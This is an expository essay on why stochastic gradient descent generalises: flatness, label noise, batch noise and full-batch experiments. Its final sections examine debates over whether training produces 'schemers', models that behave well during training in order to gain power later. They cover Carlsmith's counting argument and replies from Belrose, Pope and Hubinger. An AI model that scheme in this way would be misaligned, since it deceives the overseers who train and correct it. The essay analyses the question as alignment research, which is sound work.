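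The two-weight model reproduces the spike and the recovery, but real networks have many directions of high curvature, and these can rotate as the weights change. Wang and Roberts study this rotation in a 2026 paper in *Neural Networks*. According to the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*, they found that the directions of greatest curvature rotate during instabilities, and that this helps guide training to flatter regions. They propose that the rotation helps explain why trained networks generalise well. The mechanism supports the claim that unstable training favours flatness, but the rescaling objection still applies to the step from flatness to better predictions.

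### Examples that disagree about curvature

Small batches make the conditions for stability stricter. Wu, Ma and E illustrate this with a single weight, two training examples and two minima, at 0 and 1. At 0, the loss on each example has a curvature of 2. At 1, the curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8, which also average 2, so the two minima are equally sharp. With a learning rate of 0.7, full-batch gradient descent multiplies a small displacement from either minimum by −0.4 at each step, so it can settle at either one.

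With a batch size of 1, each SGD step near the minimum at 1 multiplies the distance to it by 0.86 or −1.66, depending on the example. One step of each kind increases the distance by 43%, so SGD eventually leaves and settles at 0, where the examples have the same curvature. The average curvature is the same at both minima, so the noise determines which one SGD reaches.

The general condition involves the non-uniformity, a measure of how much the curvature varies between examples. For batches much smaller than the training set, SGD can settle only where the non-uniformity is at most about √B/η, where B is the batch size. Smaller batches tighten this limit but leave the limit on sharpness unchanged. In experiments, however, sharpness and non-uniformity were strongly correlated, and smaller batches lowered both.

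Wu, Ma and E then restarted training from a solution that full-batch gradient descent had found on the clothing images with a learning rate of 0.1. Its non-uniformity was 45, well above the limits of 10 for batches of one and 20 for batches of four. SGD left the minimum with both batch sizes, and so did full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.3, as the theory predicted. Test accuracy rose by less than one percentage point in each case, from 80.04% to 80.73% with batches of one, 80.40% with batches of four and 80.26% with full-batch training.

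In some models, the stability condition does favour some functions over others. Wu, Zhang and Su (2022) proved for squared loss that at any minimum where SGD with batch size B and step size η is stable, the square root of the sum of squared curvatures is at most of order √B/η. Wu and Su later showed that with a batch size of 1, and a slightly different definition of stability, the sum of the curvatures (the trace of the Hessian) is at most 2/η. For full-batch gradient descent, only the largest curvature has to stay below 2/η.

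This matters in a linear model with many inputs where each coefficient is a product of two weights, w_j = a_j b_j. If every input is 1 or −1, the trace is the sum of a_j² + b_j² over all inputs, which is at least twice the sum of the |w_j|. With a learning rate of 0.1, the absolute values of the coefficients can therefore add up to at most 10 at a minimum that is stable under SGD. Stability under full-batch gradient descent only limits a_j² + b_j² to 20 for each input separately, so with 1,000 inputs the absolute values could still add up to thousands. Solutions with different coefficients make different predictions, unlike the minima of the two-weight model.

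Wu and Su tested this with 300 training examples, each with 1,000 inputs, of which only three affected the answer. They used large starting weights because small ones can themselves cause a preference for sparse solutions. As they raised the learning rate, SGD's test error fell significantly, while that of full-batch gradient descent barely changed. SGD also made the two weights in each pair nearly equal in size, however unequal they were at the start.

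For two-layer ReLU networks, Wu and Su's theory distinguishes SGD from full-batch gradient descent less clearly. At the same learning rate, the upper bound on the error is d times as large for full-batch gradient descent, where d is the number of inputs. But full-batch gradient descent can take longer steps, so Wu and Su thought it fairer to give it a learning rate √d times as large, which made the bounds equal. SGD still predicted better in their experiment, so stability can't be the whole explanation.

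These results depend on squared loss. Under cross-entropy, where the weights can keep growing, the curvature vanishes as the loss approaches zero. Wu, Ma and E point out that their approximation doesn't suit this case, which includes most image classifiers.

### Noise that persists after the fit

Under squared loss, ordinary batch noise disappears once a network fits every training target exactly. Noise in the labels does not.

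Suppose we change the target in the two-weight model at random to 1.1 or 0.9 at every step, with η = 0.1 and the weights starting at (2, 0.5). Even on the curve ab = 1, the error for the current target is 0.1 or −0.1, so each step reduces the imbalance a² − b² by at least about 0.01% on average. The imbalance halves after just under 6,000 steps and falls to about 1% of its original value after about 40,000, when the weights are fluctuating around (1, 1). With half the learning rate, this takes roughly four times as many steps.

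Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a general version. They considered squared loss, models with bounded derivatives up to third order, and independent label noise of constant variance. They showed that SGD with label noise is attracted to a perfect fit θ only if small moves to other perfect fits cannot lower

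reg(θ) = average over the training examples of |∇h(x_i, θ)|²

where h(x, θ) is the network's output and the gradient is with respect to the weights. For the two-weight model this is a² + b². For any perfect fit, it is proportional to the trace of the Hessian. The penalty can distinguish between weights that compute the same function, but it can also favour some functions over others.

Blanc and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 12 points in a plane and showed that label noise favours some functions over others. Without label noise, the networks fitted irregular curves whose shapes depended on the starting weights. With it, networks from ten random starts settled on simple curves that ran straight between points on the same line. In one comparison, training without label noise gave a curve about 5.2 units long. With noise, the network first fitted the points and then, over a much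 longer period, shortened the curve to about 4.3 units.

They also used label noise to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank five from 2,500 measurements, starting from large weights. The test error fell to zero with label noise but stayed high without it, even though gradient steps still fitted the measurements. Earlier work that Blanc and colleagues cite had shown that gradient descent can recover such matrices without label noise if the starting weights are small, so label noise can make small starting weights unnecessary.

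The theorem describes only the neighbourhood of a perfect fit. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* extends the result to longer paths. It proves that SGD with label noise eventually comes close to a point where the combined loss L + λR is almost level, with

λ = ησ²/B and R = −(1/2η) × sum of ln(1 − ηh_i/2)

where σ is the size of the label noise and h_i are the curvatures. For short steps, R is about a quarter of the trace. Long steps penalise the sharpest directions more heavily. If ηh_i is 1, the penalty is 39% larger than the trace alone would give, and if ηh_i is 1.8, it is more than two and a half times as large. The proof assumes that the model is smooth, that training starts near a perfect fit, and that η stays below the stability limit.

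In one experiment from the same paper, full-batch gradient descent trained a ResNet18 to fit every CIFAR-10 training image, but the network's test accuracy was 76%. Further training with randomly changed labels raised its test accuracy to that of a network trained with ordinary SGD from a random start. Test accuracy and the trace were strongly correlated during this further training.

### How label noise selects a function

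Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, derived how the weights move in the limit of very short steps. As in Larsson's analysis, noise across the valley of perfect fits produces a slow drift along its floor. The drift becomes noticeable after about 1/η² steps, so halving the learning rate quadruples the time in the two-weight model. Jumping to a separate valley would take a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/η.

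They applied this to the diagonal linear network of Woodworth and colleagues, where w_i = u_i² − v_i². If only a few inputs matter, SGD with label noise can find the right rule from almost any starting weights, with about as few examples as it would need from small starting weights. So label noise can take a network out of the lazy regime.

The flattest solution can differ from the one reached from small starting weights. For the single example x = (1, 2) with y = 2, small starting weights lead to w = (0, 1) and large ones to (0.4, 0.8). The trace depends on the squared inputs, so the flattest fit minimises |w1| + 4|w2| and is (2, 0). Label noise would move the network towards this solution, which uses only the first input. If the true rule were (0, 1), training with label noise from a large start would make the predictions much worse. Li and colleagues' guarantee avoids this problem by assuming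 that every input typically has the same size.

Ordinary training doesn't usually randomise labels, so these theorems don't apply to it directly. Blanc and colleagues suggest they may still be relevant, because adding label noise is equivalent to running ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains each example twice, once with its label slightly too high and once slightly too low. No network can fit both copies, so the batch noise never disappears. They conjecture that data that are merely hard to fit could have a similar effect while the errors remain large. But *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* gives an example in which ordinary batch noise drives the weights in an endless cycle instead of towards the minimum of any fixed penalty.

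### Whether noise favours volume

Noise would bring training closer to the posterior if it drew the weights towards the largest regions, but whether it does depends on how the noise is distributed among directions. Li and colleagues compared label noise with isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction. Isotropic noise makes the weights wander randomly along the valley floor and drift towards points where the product of the non-zero curvatures is lower, while label noise lowers their sum.

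Suppose that one part of the valley has curvatures of 1 and 9 in its two steep directions, and another part has curvatures of 4 and 4. Label noise favours the second part, where the sum of the curvatures is smaller (8 rather than 10), while isotropic noise favours the first, where the product is smaller (9 rather than 16). The area of the valley's cross-section below a given small loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the product, so it is a third larger in the first part. Label noise would therefore favour the part that is flatter by the sum of its curvatures, even though that part has less volume around it.

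Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, measured how actual batch noise behaves. They defined the entropy of a minimum as minus half the average logarithm of its curvatures, so a minimum with a larger volume around it has higher entropy. They trained a network with 1,320 weights on 500 small CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, using SGD with batches of 50. They compared this with full-batch gradient descent, both without noise and with added random noise that had the same variance as the batch noise for each weight but no correlations between weights.

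Averaged over 50 runs, SGD reached minima with higher entropy than either alternative. Since the artificial noise had the same variance as SGD's noise, the correlations in SGD's noise probably caused the difference. Near a minimum, batch noise is strongest in the steep directions, and Zhang, Saxe and colleagues argue that this helps SGD escape narrow regions. Among the SGD solutions, those with higher entropy tended to have lower test error.

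Rescaling the weights can change the measure as Zhang, Saxe and colleagues compute it, although they say that it does not depend on how the weights are scaled. The full formula is undefined when any curvature is zero, and overparameterised networks have many flat directions. About 10% of the curvatures they measured were also negative. They therefore left out every curvature smaller than the magnitude of the most negative one. In the two-weight model, dropping the zero curvature leaves only ln(a² + b²), which is ln 2 at (1, 1) and ln 4.25 at (2, 0.5).

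Other tests support some link between flatness and generalisation. Geiping and colleagues cite work by Jiang and colleagues in which flatness-based measures appeared to be the most promising predictors of generalisation. Several groups have proposed flatness measures that don't change when one rescales the weights. But a correlation among networks trained in similar ways need not hold more widely. Fan and colleagues found that, within a dataset, larger regions were associated with better predictions, while networks trained on more data had smaller regions and predicted far better.

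### Training on all of CIFAR-10 at once

Removing batch noise is the most direct way to measure what it adds. Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet18 using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at every step and compared it with SGD using batches of 128. To avoid introducing randomness, they standardised the network's internal signals within fixed blocks of images instead of within each batch, as is normally done. All the runs in the table used randomly cropped and mirrored images, and the accuracies are averages over five runs.

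| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings as SGD | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training with adjusted learning rates | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Most of the initial 20-point gap in accuracy between SGD and full-batch training came from poor optimisation of the full-batch runs, rather than from their lack of gradient noise. With the same number of passes through the data, full-batch training took only 300 steps. It was also unstable, with sudden spikes in the loss. Gradient clipping, which limits the length of each step, reduced the damage from these spikes and brought the training loss close to that of SGD. By then the gap in accuracy was less than two points.

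Guessing would score 10%. SGD gained 86 points over that, and full-batch training with clipping gained about 84, so this network does not need batch noise to generalise. The remaining difference still matters in practice, because closing it removed about 30% of the errors.

The gradient penalty closed it without adding noise. Earlier theoretical work had found that SGD with short but finite steps behaves on average as if it were minimising the loss plus

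(η/4) × average over batches of |∇L_B|²

where L_B is the loss on batch B. In the two-weight model, |∇L|² is r²(a² + b²), so this term favours flatter weights as long as the error r is not zero. Full-batch gradient descent has a similar term, but it uses the gradient of the average loss. Gradients from different batches can cancel in that average, which makes the term smaller. Geiping and colleagues added the penalty explicitly, using fixed blocks of 32 images. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty slightly lowered accuracy, so the penalty was necessary for the gain. Adding it to SGD made no significant difference, as one would expect if SGD already had much the same bias.

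Random cropping and mirroring still added noise. To remove it, the researchers made ten altered copies of each image before training and kept them fixed. Full-batch training with clipping and the penalty then reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same copies. Without any altered copies, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its original settings and 90.07% after retuning. Changing the settings therefore affected accuracy far more than removing the noise did.

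The results were similar for other architectures. In two deeper ResNets and a DenseNet, full-batch training with clipping was about three points behind SGD. Adding the penalty put it slightly ahead in those networks, but still half a point behind in VGG-16, an older network. These architectures all became popular through small-batch training, and Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that researchers probably chose them partly because they work well with SGD. That would tend to put full-batch training at a disadvantage in the comparison.

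These experiments isolate the effect of gradient noise. They don't separate the effect of following gradients from that of the prior, because full-batch training still takes large steps downhill from a random start, and the successful runs also used weight decay. Separating them requires a comparison with random sampling, such as the one Pakman and colleagues made on small binary networks.

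## Large language models and arguments about which goals training selects

Most comparisons between SGD and random sampling use networks trained repeatedly on a small dataset until they label every example correctly. Language models instead learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, most of which they see only once. They never reach zero training error, because the same passage can often continue in several ways.

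### A posterior for language models

The all-or-nothing likelihood is zero for every language model, since none predicts every token correctly. A gradual likelihood, like the one in singular learning theory, avoids this problem. If L(θ) is the average cross-entropy loss over n tokens, the posterior density of the weights θ is proportional to

p(θ) e^(−nL(θ))

Over a billion tokens, a difference of 0.001 in average loss changes the odds between two settings of the weights by a factor of e^1,000,000, or about 10^434,000. A preference of 200 orders of magnitude in the prior would barely change those odds, though it would be decisive among classifiers that all fit the handwritten digits. The prior matters most between models that predict the training text about equally well but differ on inputs that are rare in it. Developers usually stop training while the loss is still falling, so a comparison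 between training and random sampling would have to specify the loss at which it is made.

Fine-tuning is a further difficulty. Developers continue training a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples, or reward it for responses that people prefer. All the fine-tuning runs can then start from the same weights, so the initialisation distribution is close to a single point. Guess and check from it would return either the pretrained model or nothing.

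Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, mention a different way to bring in Bayes' rule. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, often includes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. They treat the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as evidence. For one prompt, the best compromise between reward and penalty gives a response y the probability

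π(y) ∝ π_0(y) e^(r(y)/β)

where π_0(y) is its probability under the pretrained model, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the pretrained model gives response A 90% of the time and response B 10% of the time, only B earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. The probability of B then rises to 45%. But this is a posterior over responses to a prompt, not over functions. It doesn't determine how the network will respond to prompts unlike those in training.

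### Batch noise when the data do not repeat

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested whether batch noise still affects the solution when each example appears only once. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, which contains five million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10, and trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on web text. They also trained an image network on ImageNet for ten epochs, randomly altering the images to imitate fresh data. For comparison, they trained the same networks with repeated passes over small subsets, such as 50,000 of the artificial images or about 100 million tokens of the text.

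With repeated data, runs with large batches often levelled off at a higher test loss than runs with small batches. With fresh data, large batches gave a lower loss after any given number of steps. Small batches were still useful because each step took less computation, but they did not lead to a better solution.

The result with fresh data has two possible explanations. Noise might send training to a different, worse region, or it might only scatter training around the path it would follow without noise. Vyas and colleagues call this noiseless path the "golden path". For a bowl-shaped loss with the same kind of random noise at every step, they proved that SGD follows this path exactly on average, and that more noise can only raise the expected loss.

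They tested the idea on real networks by changing the batch size during training. They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 for 2,880 steps, which was 60% of the run, and then switched to batches of 512. The loss dropped sharply, then followed almost the same curve as a run that used large batches from the start, shifted to the right because the noisy run had made less progress. If the noise had sent the network to a worse region, removing it should not have had this effect.

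Vyas and colleagues then compared the networks' predictions using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities. For example, predictions of 70% and 30% are 0.2 away from predictions of 50% and 50%. After the switch to large batches, the average distance between this network and one that had always used large batches, compared at the same loss, was almost the same as the distance between two large-batch networks with different random starts. This was true for both the images and the text.

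This is good evidence that batch noise has little lasting effect in single-pass training, at least at this scale. That leaves two of the three possible sources of bias, the prior and the act of following gradients, which the experiment doesn't separate. The switches changed the batch size but not the learning rate, so they give little information about step size. The experiment compared the effect of the switches with the difference between random starts, measured on data from the same source as the training data. If random starts lead to networks that behave differently on unusual inputs, this test would not detect it.

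### Runs that differ only in their random seed

A random seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen reported in 2020 how much such choices can matter for BERT, an early language model. They fine-tuned 100 copies of it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the examples.

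On new examples from the same source, all 100 copies had accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested pairs of sentences in which the subject and object swap places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these cases ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The copies had learned rules that give similar answers on ordinary examples but treat word order differently.

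This makes it risky to infer from similar test scores that two networks have learned the same rule. The function-by-function comparisons with the posterior have the same weakness, because they define a function by its outputs on test inputs from the same source as the training data.

However, variation between seeds is not evidence against posterior sampling. If the training data hardly constrain how a network handles word order, the posterior will be spread over many ways of handling it, and random draws from it will vary too. To test for posterior sampling, researchers would have to compare how often trained networks and random draws give each kind of answer. They could do this with small classifiers by adding inputs from a different source to the test set.

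### High and low path dependence

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, brought this question into arguments about AI goals in a 2022 talk. When training has what he calls high path dependence, similar runs can produce very different models, depending on what each model happens to learn early. When path dependence is low, all the runs reach essentially the same kind of solution, regardless of what happens early in training.

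Path dependence affects how one would predict a model's goals. If it is low, one can ignore the course of training, consider all the models that would do well in training, and ask which of them the overall biases of training favour. If it is high, one has to follow the course of training, because it might matter, for example, whether a model acquires a lasting goal before or after it understands that it is in training.

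Low path dependence and sampling from the posterior are separate properties, though people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. If the posterior is broad, different runs would give different results even if training sampled from it perfectly. The maximum-margin theorem describes training that has no lasting path dependence but still doesn't match the posterior. Researchers therefore have to show separately that runs agree with each other and that they agree with the prior.

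Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2021 study by Mingard and colleagues, presented its results to alignment researchers in a forum post. He argued that predicting how a network will behave in new situations requires understanding its inductive bias, meaning its preference among solutions that fit the training data. He thought this understanding could also help assess the risk that a network develops an internal search process with its own objective.

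Some readers concluded that researchers should study architectures and largely stop looking to SGD for an explanation. One described training as drawing weights from the initialisation distribution, conditional on their being optimal. That goes beyond the evidence, which is about functions, not weights. Another reader doubted that the scatter in the published plots ruled out a bias from SGD, but accepted after a rough calculation that the posterior was the main factor. Typical functions with a high posterior probability and the functions that SGD found both had errors of around 5%. Skalse agreed that SGD has some effect of its own.

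Another objection was that the comparison with coin-toss labellings treats all labellings as equally likely, so almost any method that tends to give similar inputs the same label will seem strongly biased towards simple functions. On this view, the experiments can't distinguish neural networks from many other statistical methods. Skalse replied that different measures of complexity usually agree, and that counting functions requires a finite set of them. But he also gave an example of a very simple rule that networks learn badly: networks trained to copy a binary number from input to output, using only odd numbers, don't reliably copy even ones. This is a serious limitation for arguments about goals, because a network's weights may not be biased towards a goal that is easy to state in words.

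### The counting argument for scheming

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* considers whether training might produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. In the strict version of the counting argument, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because it would earn high reward as a means to that goal. On this argument, the possible high-reward models include more schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, one should expect SGD to select a schemer.

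Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is a specific reason to think that training avoids it. He concedes that this reasoning is "not especially principled".

A related argument is that SGD may favour simple models, and a schemer can have a very simple goal because it can have almost any goal. Carlsmith complains that such discussions are often vague about what simplicity means and how SGD selects for it. In the version he attributes to Hubinger, a model is simpler if its algorithm takes less code to write down.

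Suppose a schemer's goal takes ten fewer bits to specify than an honest model's, and each extra bit halves the prior probability. The simpler goal alone then makes the schemer about a thousand times more likely than the honest model. But a schemer also has to work out when to act like an honest model. If that reasoning takes 20 extra bits to specify, the schemer is about a thousand times less likely overall. Carlsmith suspects that the extra reasoning matters more than the simpler goal.

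### Whether the argument would also predict overfitting

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning implies that neural networks never generalise. A network must compute a fairly specific function to predict new data well, while a network that only fits the training set can give any output on other data. There are more functions of the second kind, so by this reasoning SGD should select one of them.

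They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples. The share of these functions that give the right sum for even half of the other pairs is too small for standard software to calculate, yet the trained network generalised. An inability to overfit does not explain this, because Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new data, and such networks lay close to the ones that SGD normally finds.

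Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when we know no reason to favour one. Those probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. For a die, the principle gives a six a one-in-six chance if we count faces, but a one-in-two chance if we count only "six" and "not six". They also deny that a network contains a separate goal that we could swap for another, and regard talk of goals as a way of summarising behaviour. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

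Hubinger replied that he had never meant to count functions, and that a valid argument has to count the ways of implementing them. Suppose a network's weights hold eight million bits. If memorising the training set fixes four million of them, then 2^4,000,000 settings of the weights memorise it. If a general rule fixes only 8,000 bits, then 2^7,992,000 settings implement the rule, so nearly all the networks that fit the data follow it. Counting implementations therefore leads to the prediction that networks generalise, and the comparison with overfitting no longer refutes the argument.

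This reply corresponds to the difference between a uniform distribution over functions and the prior P(f), which is far from uniform in measurements on small networks. Belrose and Pope's example therefore defeats the strict argument if that argument counts functions, but not an argument that weights them by P(f). The weighted argument needs the new premise that schemers take up more of weight space than honest models. There might be more possible schemers' goals than honest ones, but there is no obvious reason why schemers should take up more of weight space. Nobody has measured whether they do, and the premise could be false.

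Others who discussed the essay argued that counting arguments and simplicity arguments are equivalent. A short description leaves more bits free, so one short description that leaves the goal to chance has the same total weight as a long list of arbitrary goals. This argument holds for computer programs with random bits. Whether anything similar holds for a trained network depends on the parameter-function map, and the copying example shows that short descriptions are an unreliable guide to that map.

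### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith accepts that we would have given overfitting a substantial probability before seeing any evidence, and doesn't think this unreasonable. He compares SGD to a stranger, Bob, in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know only that Bob ate out, a Chinese restaurant is a sensible guess. Learning that he played golf last week, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, would tell us little about where he eats.

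On this view, the fact that SGD avoids overfitting is evidence against scheming only if SGD does so by favouring some property that schemers lack. One candidate is consistent behaviour in training and afterwards, but a schemer is also consistent in one sense, because it pursues the same goal throughout. Another is simplicity, but by the earlier argument, schemers can have simpler goals.

The reply shows that good generalisation doesn't settle whether scheming is likely. But it gives little support to a high probability of scheming, because a guess based on numbers alone depends on how the outcomes are counted, and the natural way of counting functions was wrong by an enormous factor. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general pattern as expecting the more numerous outcome "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer one. The measured bias of the prior is such a reason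 in the case of overfitting, but the two sides disagree about whether there is one for scheming.

Belrose and Pope believe that neural networks are biased against schemers, because networks tend to favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically on subtle signs that it could succeed. The experiments on small networks give this some support, since random networks rarely compute functions that change abruptly, such as parity, even when those functions have short descriptions. But two situations that look similar in the text may be far apart in the representations a large language model forms across its many layers. Attention layers also multiply signals together, and multiplication raised the complexity of random networks in Teney and colleagues' experiments. So a large language model may still change its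 behaviour abruptly, even though small networks prefer smooth functions.

In a separate forum comment, Belrose argues that the important question is how deep learning generalises. Developers can already steer a model's behaviour well in training, and she thinks the evidence from language models suggests that this behaviour will carry over fairly well to new domains.

### What experiments on small networks can test

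| Premise | Who needs it | Can small networks test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training reaches fitting functions roughly in proportion to their prior probability | Anyone who argues from counts or simplicity and ignores the path of training | Yes, including on inputs from new sources |
| Among capable models that earn high reward, schemers have more prior probability | Those who use counting or simplicity to predict scheming | No |
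| The bias that makes classifiers generalise also favours the intended goals | Those who infer from good generalisation that scheming is unlikely | In part, with simple agents |
| Early events in training determine the final goal | Those who reason from the path of training | In part |

The second premise concerns models that can plan and understand their situation. Guess and check can't test it, because random weights essentially never produce such a model. Listing possible goals in words doesn't help either, unless one knows how much of weight space each goal takes up.

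For the third premise, a reader of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to seek the coin. When they put the coin in a random place in a few per cent of the training games, the agent learned to seek it. Counting the possible rules would have suggested that the agent was likely to learn a strange rule that fitted the few altered games and failed elsewhere. The experiment supports the view that networks tend to generalise in sensible ways, but it also shows that an agent can learn a plausible wrong goal when the data don't distinguish it from the right one. A schemer would be harder to correct this way, because it would also behave as desired in the altered games.

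Carlsmith also discusses two arguments for scheming that depend on the path of training, so they could hold even if all counting arguments fail. In one, a model picks up a goal that happens to go with high reward, later comes to understand that it is in training, and then behaves well to protect that goal. In the other, the model already understands its situation, but its goal doesn't yet lead to the highest reward. SGD then makes whatever nearby change raises the reward, and turning the model into a schemer may be a smaller change than giving it the intended goal. Experiments on small networks can test whether the order of learning has lasting effects. Liu and colleagues found such an effect in networks that first memorised random labels, though it was large only under plain SGD. Testing the rest of either argument would require a model that understands it is in training.
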